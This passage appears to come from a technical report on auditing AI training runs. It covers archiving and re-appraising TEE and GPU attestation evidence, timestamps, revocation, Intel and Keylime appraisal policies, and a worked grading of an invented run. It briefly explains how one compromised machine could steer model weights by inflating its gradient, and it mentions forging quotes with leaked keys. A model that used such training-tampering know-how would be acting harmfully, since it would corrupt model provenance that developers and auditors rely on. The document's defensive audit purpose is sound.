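The step from B-LT to B-LTA is easy to underestimate. A commenter on the draft standard asked whether a timestamp on the signature was enough proof of existence. ETSI's *Disposition of Comments EN 319102 1v0120* (2015) records the reply that such a timestamp covers only the signature and proves nothing about the certificate or its revocation status.

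The draft illustrates the consequence with a signed and timestamped document. An archivist later adds the revocation lists and puts a second timestamp over everything. Years afterwards, the authority that issued the signer's certificate has its own certificate revoked. With only the first timestamp, the result is INDETERMINATE, because whoever controls the authority's key could have made up the revocation list. The second timestamp proves that the list existed before the authority's revocation, so the result becomes TOTAL-PASSED.

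For a training archive, the equivalent event would be the theft of Intel's intermediate key. The thief could issue PCK certificates for machines that never existed and publish revocation lists that omit them. A timestamp over the complete quote file covers the PCK certificate inside it, but the revocation lists are separate and need their own timestamp. GPU certificates also arrive separately from the GPU's report. The simplest solution is to put each quote in the hash tree together with all the files needed to check it.

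Even a B-LTA archive can lack material needed to verify an attestation, because no signature level requires archiving the training image, the event log or the appraisal policy.

### Expiry, revocation and the date a key became unsafe

A certificate can stop being valid for reasons that have very different consequences for old quotes.

**Expiry** is the planned end of a certificate's life and is not evidence that the key was compromised. A quote that provably existed before the expiry date remains as trustworthy as it was. But the issuer may stop tracking the certificate once it expires, so a later theft of the key could go unreported.

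**Revocation for key compromise** means that someone else may be able to sign with the key. Only quotes that provably existed before the key was stolen are safe, and the theft usually happens before the revocation.

**Revocation for another reason**, such as a replacement certificate or the end of a service, doesn't cast doubt on earlier signatures. If the issuer gives no reason, the auditor should assume the key was compromised, as in ETSI's chain model.

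**An invalidity date** is an optional field in RFC 5280, the standard for revocation lists. It records when the issuer knows or suspects the key became unsafe, which can be earlier than the revocation date. Suppose Intel revokes a certificate on 10 November 2031 with an invalidity date of 1 April 2031. A quote first timestamped in June 2031 existed before the revocation, but its timestamp is later than the invalidity date. The quote would pass under ETSI's procedure, which moves T to the revocation time. An auditor should use the invalidity date instead and reject the quote.

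The vendors do not all send these signals in the same way:

| Signal | Intel | AMD | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Dates in certificates and collateral | Dates in certificates | Dates in certificates; "expired" in version 3 of its results |
| Revocation | Revocation lists | Revocation list | OCSP responses |
| Reason for revocation | Optional in the list format | Optional in the list format | Optional in OCSP; NVIDIA's verifier recognises a temporary hold |
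| Invalidity date | Optional in the list format | Optional in the list format | Optional in OCSP |
| Flaw in the firmware | New status in TCB info | Security bulletin | Revocation of the RIM's certificate |

Since reasons and invalidity dates are optional, the auditor has to check each saved entry for them. A vendor's public announcement can supply missing details. When Intel revoked the key of the TEE.fail bot in November 2025, for example, the researchers' account of the attack gave a better idea of when the key had leaked than the revocation date did. The archive should include such announcements alongside the lists.

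When a certificate is on temporary hold, ETSI's procedure continues to the remaining checks if the signature provably existed before the hold began. Otherwise the result is INDETERMINATE with the code TRY_LATER. An auditor who gets that code using an OCSP response saved in April 2028 should look for a response from a later month, since NVIDIA may have lifted the hold or made it permanent.

The last row of the table matters most for attestations. Intel and AMD can report a firmware flaw without revoking any certificate, so a procedure that checks only certificates will miss it. NVIDIA does use revocation to withdraw a driver or VBIOS version, but under the European rule the withdrawn version's signature can still pass. Suppose NVIDIA publishes a RIM in January 2028, the archivist gets a timestamp for it in March, and NVIDIA revokes the RIM's certificate in 2030 because the driver has a serious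 flaw. The RIM provably existed before the revocation, so its signature passes. That is the right result for a contemporaneous appraisal, because NVIDIA endorsed the driver in 2028. In a hindsight appraisal, it would hide NVIDIA's warning about the flaw.

### What happened with signed software

Software companies faced expired certificates long before anyone archived attestations. A company signs a program with a certificate that lasts a few years, but its customers may run the program for decades. The usual solution is a timestamp showing that the company signed the program while the certificate was valid, so that the program can still pass signature checks after the certificate expires.

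NVIDIA's signing certificates show what can happen without that proof. In February 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into the company. The stolen data included two code-signing certificates that had expired in 2014 and 2018, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to sign malware.

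Jones (2022), in *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*, explains that from version 1607, Windows 10 required new drivers to have a signature from Microsoft itself, but exempted drivers signed with a certificate issued before 29 July 2015. The exemption was presumably meant to keep old drivers working. It also meant that Windows could not distinguish a driver signed in 2013 from malware signed in 2022 with the same key. As a stopgap, administrators could write their own rules to block particular certificates.

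Rejecting every signature with an expired certificate would have blocked the malware, but also every genuine old driver. NVIDIA's attestation tools already apply this rule, under which all archived evidence eventually fails verification. A better rule is to accept a signature with an expired certificate only if a timestamp shows that the signature existed before the certificate expired. Genuine drivers with timestamps would have kept working, and a thief in 2022 could not have persuaded an honest timestamping authority to date a signature to 2014.

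Microsoft faced a much larger expiry in 2026. Secure Boot is the feature that lets a Windows computer start only with trusted software, and its original certificates date from 2011. One of them expired on 24 June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*. Months earlier, Microsoft had explained in *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) that a computer that didn't receive the new certificates in time would still start and run normally. But it could no longer get new protection for the start-up process, including new versions of the start-up software, fixes for newly found flaws and additions to the list of software that Secure Boot should block.

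Secure Boot shows that an expired certificate can still support old signatures even though it can no longer be used to sign new updates. If Secure Boot had treated expiry as failure, a great many computers would have stopped starting. It is a less direct precedent for timestamps than driver signing, because Microsoft describes the result without saying how the firmware determines whether an old signature is acceptable.

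The stolen certificates show the opposite, and the two cases together suggest that an expiry date is a poor test on its own. Whether an auditor can trust an old signature depends on when someone made it and who had the key at the time. Microsoft's warning also applies to archives. A computer without the new certificates keeps accepting old start-up software but receives no information about flaws found since. Similarly, an auditor who runs a perfect contemporaneous appraisal with collateral from 2028 will find that every signature verifies, but the file will contain none of the later warnings.

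### Where the comparison fails

In law, an electronic signature mostly serves to show whether someone committed to a document on a given date. If a company signs a contract in March 2028 and its certificate expires or its signing key leaks in 2031, the company is still bound by the contract. The European rules are meant to prevent such later events from undoing an earlier commitment.

A quote commits nobody to anything. It is evidence of a fact, namely that certain software ran on a certain chip, and later discoveries can change how much that evidence is worth. A small calculation shows the difference. By Bayes' rule,

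odds after seeing the quote = odds before × P(valid quote if the record is true) / P(valid quote if the record is false)

Suppose, using invented figures, that before seeing the quote an auditor thinks a developer's record is four times as likely to be true as false. An honest run always produces a valid quote. In 2028 the auditor believes a cheat would have a one in a thousand chance of producing one, so the quote raises the odds that the record is true from 4 to 4,000. In 2031 researchers publish a flaw, and the auditor now thinks a cheat in 2028 would have had a one in five chance, which lowers the odds to 20. The signature has not changed and the quote still passes every step of ETSI's procedure, but it is 200 times weaker as evidence.

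The European rules from ETSI also assume that when an algorithm fails, the owner controlled the key until experts declared the algorithm unsafe. This is fairly reasonable for people signing contracts, since most have good reason to protect their keys and report their loss. But an auditor may suspect the operator of a training cluster, who could have used an attack like TEE.fail on its own chips before anyone had declared anything unsafe.

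ETSI separates a signature's technical validity from whether it meets the requirements of a particular law or specification. A similar division works for attestations. The procedure can establish that Intel issued the TCB info filed with a quote and, provided nobody had stolen the key by then, that a genuine key signed the quote by a certain date. The auditor has to appraise separately whether the machine was secure enough, using firmware statuses, advisories and published attacks.

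Later knowledge can also help a developer, as when Intel corrected the recovery 19 collateral that had given properly patched machines a bad status.

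## Re-appraising a whole training run, with a worked example

Whether an auditor judges a machine secure enough for its quote to be believed depends on the knowledge the auditor applies. A contemporaneous appraisal uses what was known when the quote was signed, and a hindsight appraisal uses what is known on the day of the check.

### Why a report needs both appraisals

A contemporaneous appraisal gives the same result every time because its inputs never change. A contract can therefore refer to it, and a developer can work out in 2026 what an auditor will find in 2033. A hindsight appraisal's result can change with every new advisory.

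Re-appraising old quotes also becomes less useful over time for distinguishing patched machines from unpatched ones. If Intel meets its target of two TCB recoveries a year, a machine that had every available patch in early 2026 will be about fifteen recoveries behind by mid-2033. Its old quotes will then be OutOfDate, as will those from a machine whose operator never installed a fix. Only an appraisal made around the time of the quotes can distinguish the two machines.

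The contemporaneous appraisal also has a weakness, because it ignores flaws discovered after the run. Suppose two developers train on fully patched machines of different types, and in 2030 researchers discover that on one type the cloud provider's software could rewrite protected memory. Both runs will always pass a contemporaneous appraisal, although the model trained on the flawed type may not match its record.

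Merging the two results into one verdict would hide one of these differences, so the report should give both, each with its date, collateral edition and policy.

The auditor runs Intel's verification library twice on each quote, once with the collateral saved during the run and once with the newest TCB info. The auditor can try giving the library the date of the run both times. Neither the old chip certificate nor the new TCB info had expired on that date, so the second check should return today's status without an expiry warning, although Intel doesn't document this use.

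### Keylime's durable attestation

The developers of Keylime, the open-source tool for attesting machines with a TPM, designed a feature for repeating old appraisals, which they call durable attestation. Keylime's verifier normally collects a machine's records, reaches a verdict and overwrites the records at the next check. With durable attestation it keeps them all. In the 2023 design that Red Hat describes, an auditor repeats an old check like this:

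1. Authenticate the registration record, which links the TPM to its signing key, using the record's digital signature and the transparency log.
2. Check the TPM's signature on the stored quote with that key, and look for repeated nonces or timer readings out of sequence.
3. Use the quote to authenticate the rest of the record, such as the log of what the machine loaded.
4. Retrieve the policy from the time of the check and authenticate it in the same way as the registration record.
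5. Compare the record with the policy and give a verdict.

The result should match the original verdict, because the same code processes the same inputs. The auditor doesn't need Keylime for this, since the records are in open formats that other tools can read.

An auditor who repeats a check with its original policy is doing a contemporaneous appraisal. The auditor can also change the policy and ask what would have happened, and Red Hat gives two groups of such questions. The first is whether the machines would have passed a stricter policy and, if not, what percentage would have. The second is about a newly discovered flaw, including when a machine was first and last exposed to it and how long the operator took on average to install fixes. An auditor needs the same facts for a hindsight appraisal.

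In April 2023 the implementation was under way, and Red Hat expected it to be an experimental option at first. It is still optional. According to its manual, the verifier "optionally performs" durable attestation (Keylime, 2025). The June 2026 documentation for release 7.14.2 lists settings for a permanent store, a transparency log and a timestamp authority, but their addresses are all empty by default (Keylime, 2026). The table of contents has no chapter on the feature, though the documentation is marked as incomplete. To turn the feature on in the registrar, which creates the registration records, the operator has to supply the import path of a Python module, according to Keylime's manual page for the registrar.

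An operator can build on Keylime's durable attestation but should expect some setup. It is designed for TPM evidence, so a training run with TDX quotes and GPU reports would need additional records.

### Intel's policies on old evidence

Intel's software separates evidence from policy in a similar way. In its Appraisal Engine developer guide, Intel (2024) describes one function that verifies a quote against collateral and returns a token with the machine's status, TCB date and applicable advisories. Another function applies one or more policies to that token. An auditor can therefore verify an archived quote once and try several policies on the result.

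These are the main fields of a policy for the platform:

| Field | When the machine fails | Does the result depend on the clock? |
|---|---|---|
| accepted_tcb_status | It has a status that is not on the list | No |
| platform_grace_period | Its TCB date plus the grace period is in the past | Yes |
| collateral_grace_period | The collateral's expiry date plus the grace period is in the past | Yes |
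| min_tcb_date | Its TCB date is before the minimum | No |
| min_eval_num | The collateral's evaluation data number is below the minimum | No |
| rejected_advisory_ids | An advisory on the list applies to it | No |

The function that applies the policies accepts a date from the caller, but Intel documents this date only as a way to test whether the collateral has expired. The guide compares the platform's grace period with the "current time". An auditor who wants to be certain of the result can replace the grace period with a fixed minimum:

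minimum TCB date = date of signing − grace period

For a quote signed on 20 February 2026 and a grace period of seven months, the minimum would be 20 July 2025. Re-appraisal will then give the same result in whatever year it is run.

An auditor can also use the minimum evaluation number for old evidence. Intel's example policy with this field allows expired collateral if its number is high enough, so the auditor can require collateral from a particular recovery or later without needing it to be current.

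Leaving out the platform policy can change the verdict without warning. If the caller supplies none, the engine looks for one on a local cache server, which the provider typically controls in a cloud. If it finds none there, it applies a strict built-in policy. An auditor in 2033 could unknowingly judge a 2026 quote by the cloud provider's latest rules.

The policy for the virtual machine itself requires only the fields for the machine's attributes, which include whether it was in debug mode. The measurement of its image is optional, and in Intel's example the measurement lines are disabled until the user fills them in. An auditor who forgets to fill them in could accept a quote from any virtual machine that wasn't in debug mode, whatever software it ran.

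The engine also has functions that confirm which policies and quote produced a given result. If the archive keeps each result with its policies and quote, a later reader can check that nobody substituted a result from a more lenient policy.

### Grades in place of pass or fail

A single pass or fail can't express two appraisals, and it also hides the difference between a bad machine and a missing file. Five grades would cover the cases an auditor is likely to meet:

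| Grade | Meaning | What the report should add |
|---|---|---|
| Sound then and now | The machine had every required fix, and no flaw found since undermines its evidence | The date of the hindsight appraisal |
| Sound then, exposed since | The machine had every required fix, but someone later found a flaw in it | The name of the flaw |
| Exposed at the time | The vendor or researchers had already published a flaw that the machine still had | The name of the flaw, and how long it had been public |
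| Authenticity uncertain | The signing key may have leaked before the earliest date by which the quote provably existed | Both dates |
| Not checkable | The archive lacks something the check needs | The missing item |

The last two grades in the table both leave the auditor with no reliable evidence from that machine for that day. If the TCB info is missing, the auditor can't assess the machine's firmware, and if the quote may be a forgery, the firmware versions in it may be false.

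A quote can be "not checkable" even when nothing is missing from the archive. Intel's guide describes an error that occurs when the TCB info is too old to have an entry for the machine's TDX module, possibly because the machine was newer than the TCB info. TCB info from a slightly later date may make the quote checkable.

The report should list evidence that contradicts the developer's record as a failed check rather than place it on this scale. For example, the check fails if the quote contains the measurement of a different training image.

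The grades depend on whom the auditor suspects. By 1 December 2025, the TEE.fail attack had been public for almost five weeks, and it works on fully patched 5th generation Xeons. If the developer had physical access to such machines, the auditor should grade every quote from that date on as "exposed at the time". If the developer rented them from a cloud company with guarded buildings, the auditor can reasonably assume the attack was not used, but should state that assumption in the report.

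### Questions about an exposed platform

An auditor who finds a flaw in an old platform should ask whether it could have made the training record false. Three questions help decide this. A firm no to any of them is enough to set the flaw aside, but an answer of "unknown" is not enough.

**Did the flaw affect integrity?** A data leak matters here only if the exposed memory held signing keys. Intel states in its advisories whether it expects a flaw to compromise confidentiality, integrity or both.

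**Could this operator have exploited the flaw?** Some attacks need a device inside the server, others need control of the host software, and some need only another program on the same processor. A developer who rents virtual machines normally has neither physical access nor control of the host. The cloud company has both but may have no motive to falsify its customer's record. The auditor should also ask whether the two could have colluded, for instance because the cloud company owns part of the developer.

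**Was the flaw reachable in this configuration?** The processor model may rule a flaw out. Recovery 20 covered six groups of flaws, and Intel's table lists two of them as not affecting 5th generation Xeons. A flaw may also require a particular setting. The verification result shows some settings, such as whether hyper-threading was on, but most of the host's settings don't appear in a quote, so the auditor has to rely on the operator's records for those.

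The auditor will seldom learn whether anyone did exploit the flaw, so a lack of reported attacks shouldn't earn a platform a better grade.

### A run from December 2025 to May 2026

Consider an invented training run from 1 December 2025 to 31 May 2026. It lasts 31 + 31 + 28 + 31 + 30 + 31 = 182 days. An auditor checks it on 1 June 2033 under these assumptions:

- The run uses 100 machines, each with 5th generation Xeon processors and eight H100 GPUs.
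- Every machine produces a TDX quote and eight GPU reports at noon UTC each day, which makes 18,200 quotes and 145,600 GPU reports.
- Each quote includes the hash of the latest checkpoint, and the last quotes include the hash of the finished model.
- The machines have all the fixes for recovery 20 when the run begins.
- On the morning of 1 March, the operator installs the fix for recovery 21 on every machine and restarts the virtual machines from the last checkpoint.
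- The developer rents the machines and controls neither the hardware nor the host software.
- The archive is complete. All software measurements and GPU reports match their reference values, and the TCB info has an entry for the TDX module.

Every chip certificate has expired by the day of the check, so the auditor first establishes with timestamps and archived revocation lists that the quotes are genuine. The firmware status then depends on the collateral:

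| Collateral | Recovery it reflects | Days out of date | Quotes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, from the day of each quote | 18 until 12 May, then 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Early, from the day of each quote | 20 until 9 February, then 21 | 19 | 1,900 |
| Recovery 21 for the whole run | 21 | 90 | 9,000 |

The default collateral never requires more than the machines already have. The early collateral requires the new TDX module from 10 February, and the operator installs it on 1 March, so the machines are out of date from 10 to 28 February. If the auditor applies recovery 21 to the whole run, the machines are out of date for all of December, January and February, which is 31 + 31 + 28 = 90 days.

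The count of 19 days starts on the calendar date of the recovery. Intel aims to update its service at around 11 p.m. Pacific time, which on 10 February was 7 a.m. UTC on 11 February. The quotes from noon UTC on 10 February predate that, so an auditor who compares exact times will count 18 days. Either count is acceptable, but the report should specify which one it uses.

A verifier using early collateral at the time could also have found no outdated days, because TCB info is valid for 30 days. A copy from 9 February could still be in use on 1 March, and it would rate every machine UpToDate until the patch. An auditor should use the newest edition available on each date to establish what Intel had disclosed by then, and the cached copy only to establish what the relying party saw.

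Without the restart on 1 March, the auditor could have found more than 19 days that failed. Intel's list of statuses includes TDRelaunchAdvised, evidently for virtual machines that keep running while the operator replaces the TDX module, and a policy that accepts only UpToDate would reject that status.

### How different policies treat the 19 days

Whether 19 days is too long to leave a published flaw unpatched is a matter of policy. Assume that Intel's entry for a machine at recovery 20 has a TCB date of 12 August 2025.

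Intel's sample policy for its hosted verifier has a seven-month grace period, so the old firmware is acceptable until 12 March 2026 and all 19 days pass. A sample policy in the Appraisal Engine guide has a 120-day grace period, which ends on 10 December 2025, so all 19 days fail.

The 120-day grace period gives this result even though the operator installed the fix within three weeks, because Intel counts it from the TCB date of the machine's old firmware, not from the day the new fix came out. By 10 February that date was 182 days in the past, so the grace period had ended before the machines became out of date. A relying party that wants to give operators 120 days to install each fix has to compare the quote's date with the date of the recovery instead.

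Other policies produce different results. If the auditor requires an evaluation number of at least 20, the default collateral fails for the whole run, whatever the state of the machines, because its number was 18 and then 19. If the policy rejects INTEL-SA-01314, one of the two advisories behind recovery 21, the machines fail on 90 days when checked against recovery 21 collateral. They pass on every day with the default collateral, because the lists for recoveries 18 and 19 can't include a later advisory.

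The operator's record looks reasonable. It installed the fix in 19 days, when Intel's default allowed twelve months. A regulator examining whether the provider took proper care would have little to object to, even though the strictest policy rejects 1,900 quotes.

### The hindsight appraisal in 2033

Applying recovery 21 to the whole run reflects only what was known by February 2026. A check in 2033 has to account for everything published since, and one later disclosure already changes the result. The TDX module the operator installed on 1 March still had the flaws Intel disclosed in August 2026, so all 182 days were exposed to them.

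The auditor next goes through the three questions. One of the August flaws, which Intel rated high severity, could affect integrity. If the advisory shows that an attacker needs control of the host, the developer could not have exploited it alone, though the cloud company could have. Suppose that the auditor finds nothing in the configuration that rules the flaw out. The days then have these grades:

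| Period | Days | Known at the time | Found later | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December to 9 February | 71 | All published fixes installed | Flaws from recovery 21 and August 2026 | Sound then, exposed since |
| 10 to 28 February | 19 | Fix for recovery 21 published but not installed | Flaws from August 2026 | Exposed at the time |
| 1 March to 31 May | 92 | All published fixes installed | Flaws from August 2026 | Sound then, exposed since |

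No day qualifies as "sound then and now", even though the operator patched promptly and the archive is perfect. By 2033 there will almost certainly be more flaws to add to the list. A long list doesn't necessarily make the record less credible, because one flaw that the developer could have exploited matters more than ten that it couldn't.

### If one machine's key leaked

Suppose that in 2029 someone finds machine 17's signing key for sale on the internet. Assume the thief can sign for both firmware levels the machine had during the run. The auditor has to grade the machine's 182 quotes again. The result depends on when the key leaked and on the earliest date by which the archive can prove each quote existed.

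If the thief took the key in early 2029, any timestamp from 2026 is early enough. If the thief took it on 15 April 2026, in the middle of the run, the frequency of the timestamps makes a large difference:

| Timestamps on the quotes | Uncertain days if the key leaked in early 2029 | Uncertain days if it leaked on 15 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0 | 47 |
| One at the end of the run | 0 | 182 |
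| None | 182 | 182 |

Daily timestamps prove that the 135 quotes from before 15 April existed before the leak. The 47 from 15 April to 31 May could be forgeries. A single timestamp on 31 May would not prove this for any of the quotes, because someone with the key could have forged the whole set in the last six weeks of the run and dated the first quotes to December.

The date of a leak is often uncertain. With daily timestamps, an auditor who learns in 2035 that the leak happened a month earlier than previously thought can move the boundary by a month and keep the rest of the evidence. If there were only one timestamp at the end, the auditor could lose the evidence from all 182 days. Daily timestamps would require only 182 tokens instead of one.

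The other 99 machines might make up for missing timestamps. The developer could write the training software so that each machine sends the others its own nonce and accepts no results from a machine until that machine returns a fresh quote containing the nonce. The measurement in each quote covers this software. If the other machines' quotes are genuine and the auditor has read the source code, those quotes are evidence that machine 17 passed live checks throughout the run.

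That would be strong evidence if the key leaked in 2029, even without timestamps, because to fake it the developer would have to repeat the run on 99 genuine machines after obtaining the stolen key. It doesn't help with quotes signed after a leak in April 2026, because quotes signed with a stolen key would have passed the live checks too.

### From machines and days to the finished model

The auditor now has a grade for each of 18,200 machine-days, but a customer wants a verdict on one model. Averaging the grades would be misleading, because the machines do not train parts of the model in isolation.

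In the common arrangement called data-parallel training, every machine starts a step with the same weights, the numbers that make up the model. Each machine processes different data and computes a gradient, which shows how to change the weights to improve the model on that data. The machines then average their gradients. In the simplest version, with w for the weights, g₁ to g₁₀₀ for the gradients and r for the step size,

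new w = w − r × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀₀) / 100

An attacker who controls machine 17 and wants to shift the weights by an amount d can add −100 × d / r to its gradient. After the averaging, every machine has the shifted weights. One machine in a hundred can therefore change the model in any chosen direction, unless the software limits how much a gradient can contribute. Even with a limit, the attacker can make a smaller change at each step for days.

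The change also carries over into later steps, because every machine computes its next gradient from the altered weights and every later checkpoint descends from them. Clean training afterwards may weaken the effect, but no attestation can show that it did, since even a perfect quote from May proves only that the right software continued from whatever weights it had.

The model's grade should therefore be the worst grade of any machine on any day that contributed to it:

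grade of the model = lowest grade over all contributing machines and days

Each machine's grade for a day follows the same rule, so one missing GPU report makes that machine-day "not checkable", even if the TDX quote and the other seven reports are fine. The connections between days need a grade too. If the checkpoint recorded in the first quotes after the restart on 1 March differed from the one in the last quotes before it, the evidence from December to February would describe some other model, and the finished model's attested history would begin on 1 March with weights of unknown origin.

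A checkpoint's grade depends only on the training that led up to it, so a weakness later in the run doesn't affect it. The checkpoint from 9 February depends only on the first 71 days and is graded "sound then, exposed since". The finished model depends on all 182 days, including the 19 unpatched ones, so it is graded "exposed at the time".

Used alone, the rule is too harsh for a large run. Suppose that each of the 18,200 machine-days has a one in 10,000 chance of a missing file from an ordinary fault such as a failed disk. The chance that the archive is complete is

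0.9999¹⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 16%

so about five out of six honest runs would be "not checkable". A report should therefore state how many machine-days have the lowest grade, when they occurred and what other evidence covers them. One missing quote from a machine with valid quotes on the days before and after is a small gap. The same gap on all 100 machines for three days would be much more suspicious.

When all the machines have the same firmware, one flaw exposes all of them at once. The auditor therefore can't treat the other 99 machines as evidence that machine 17 was sound, and shouldn't multiply the probabilities for separate machines as if they were independent. A developer who wants more robust evidence could use processors from two vendors, but a single exploited machine would still be enough to alter the weights. The second vendor's machines would help only if the developer used them to repeat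 some of the work and compared the results.

### Improving the grade by retraining

Retraining randomly chosen stretches between checkpoints can resolve some of the doubt about the 19 unpatched days. If the developer kept a checkpoint for every hour, there are 456 one-hour stretches from 10 to 28 February. If s of them involved tampering and an outside operator tests c of them, the chance of testing at least one altered stretch is roughly

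1 − (1 − s/456)ᶜ

If an attacker altered 46 stretches, about a tenth of the total, testing 22 stretches gives about a 90% chance of including at least one altered stretch. These tests take as much computing as 22 hours of the original run, or half a percent of the whole. If the attacker altered only one stretch, the same number of tests has less than a 5% chance of including it. Checking every stretch would take 19 days on 100 machines.

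Spot checks are therefore likely to catch slow, continuous tampering but can easily miss one brief intervention. The software could reduce this weakness by limiting how much the weights can change in an hour, so that an attacker would have to alter many stretches of the run to achieve much.

### The auditor's verdict

Assume that the archive has daily timestamps, that machine 17's key leaked in early 2029, and that nobody has retrained any part of the run. The auditor could report on the model as follows:

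- **Authenticity:** All 18,200 quotes provably existed by the end of the day they were signed, nearly three years before the only known key leak.
- **At the time:** By Intel's early collateral, the machines were fully patched on 163 of the 182 days. From 10 to 28 February they lacked a published fix, for INTEL-SA-01397 and INTEL-SA-01314. By the default collateral they were up to date throughout.
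- **In hindsight:** All 182 days were exposed to flaws that Intel disclosed in August 2026, at least one of which could have affected integrity.
- **Assumption:** The developer had no access to the hardware or the host software. Anyone with physical access could have used TEE.fail to forge evidence on any day of the run.
- **Grade of the finished model on 1 June 2033:** Exposed at the time, because of the 19 days in February.
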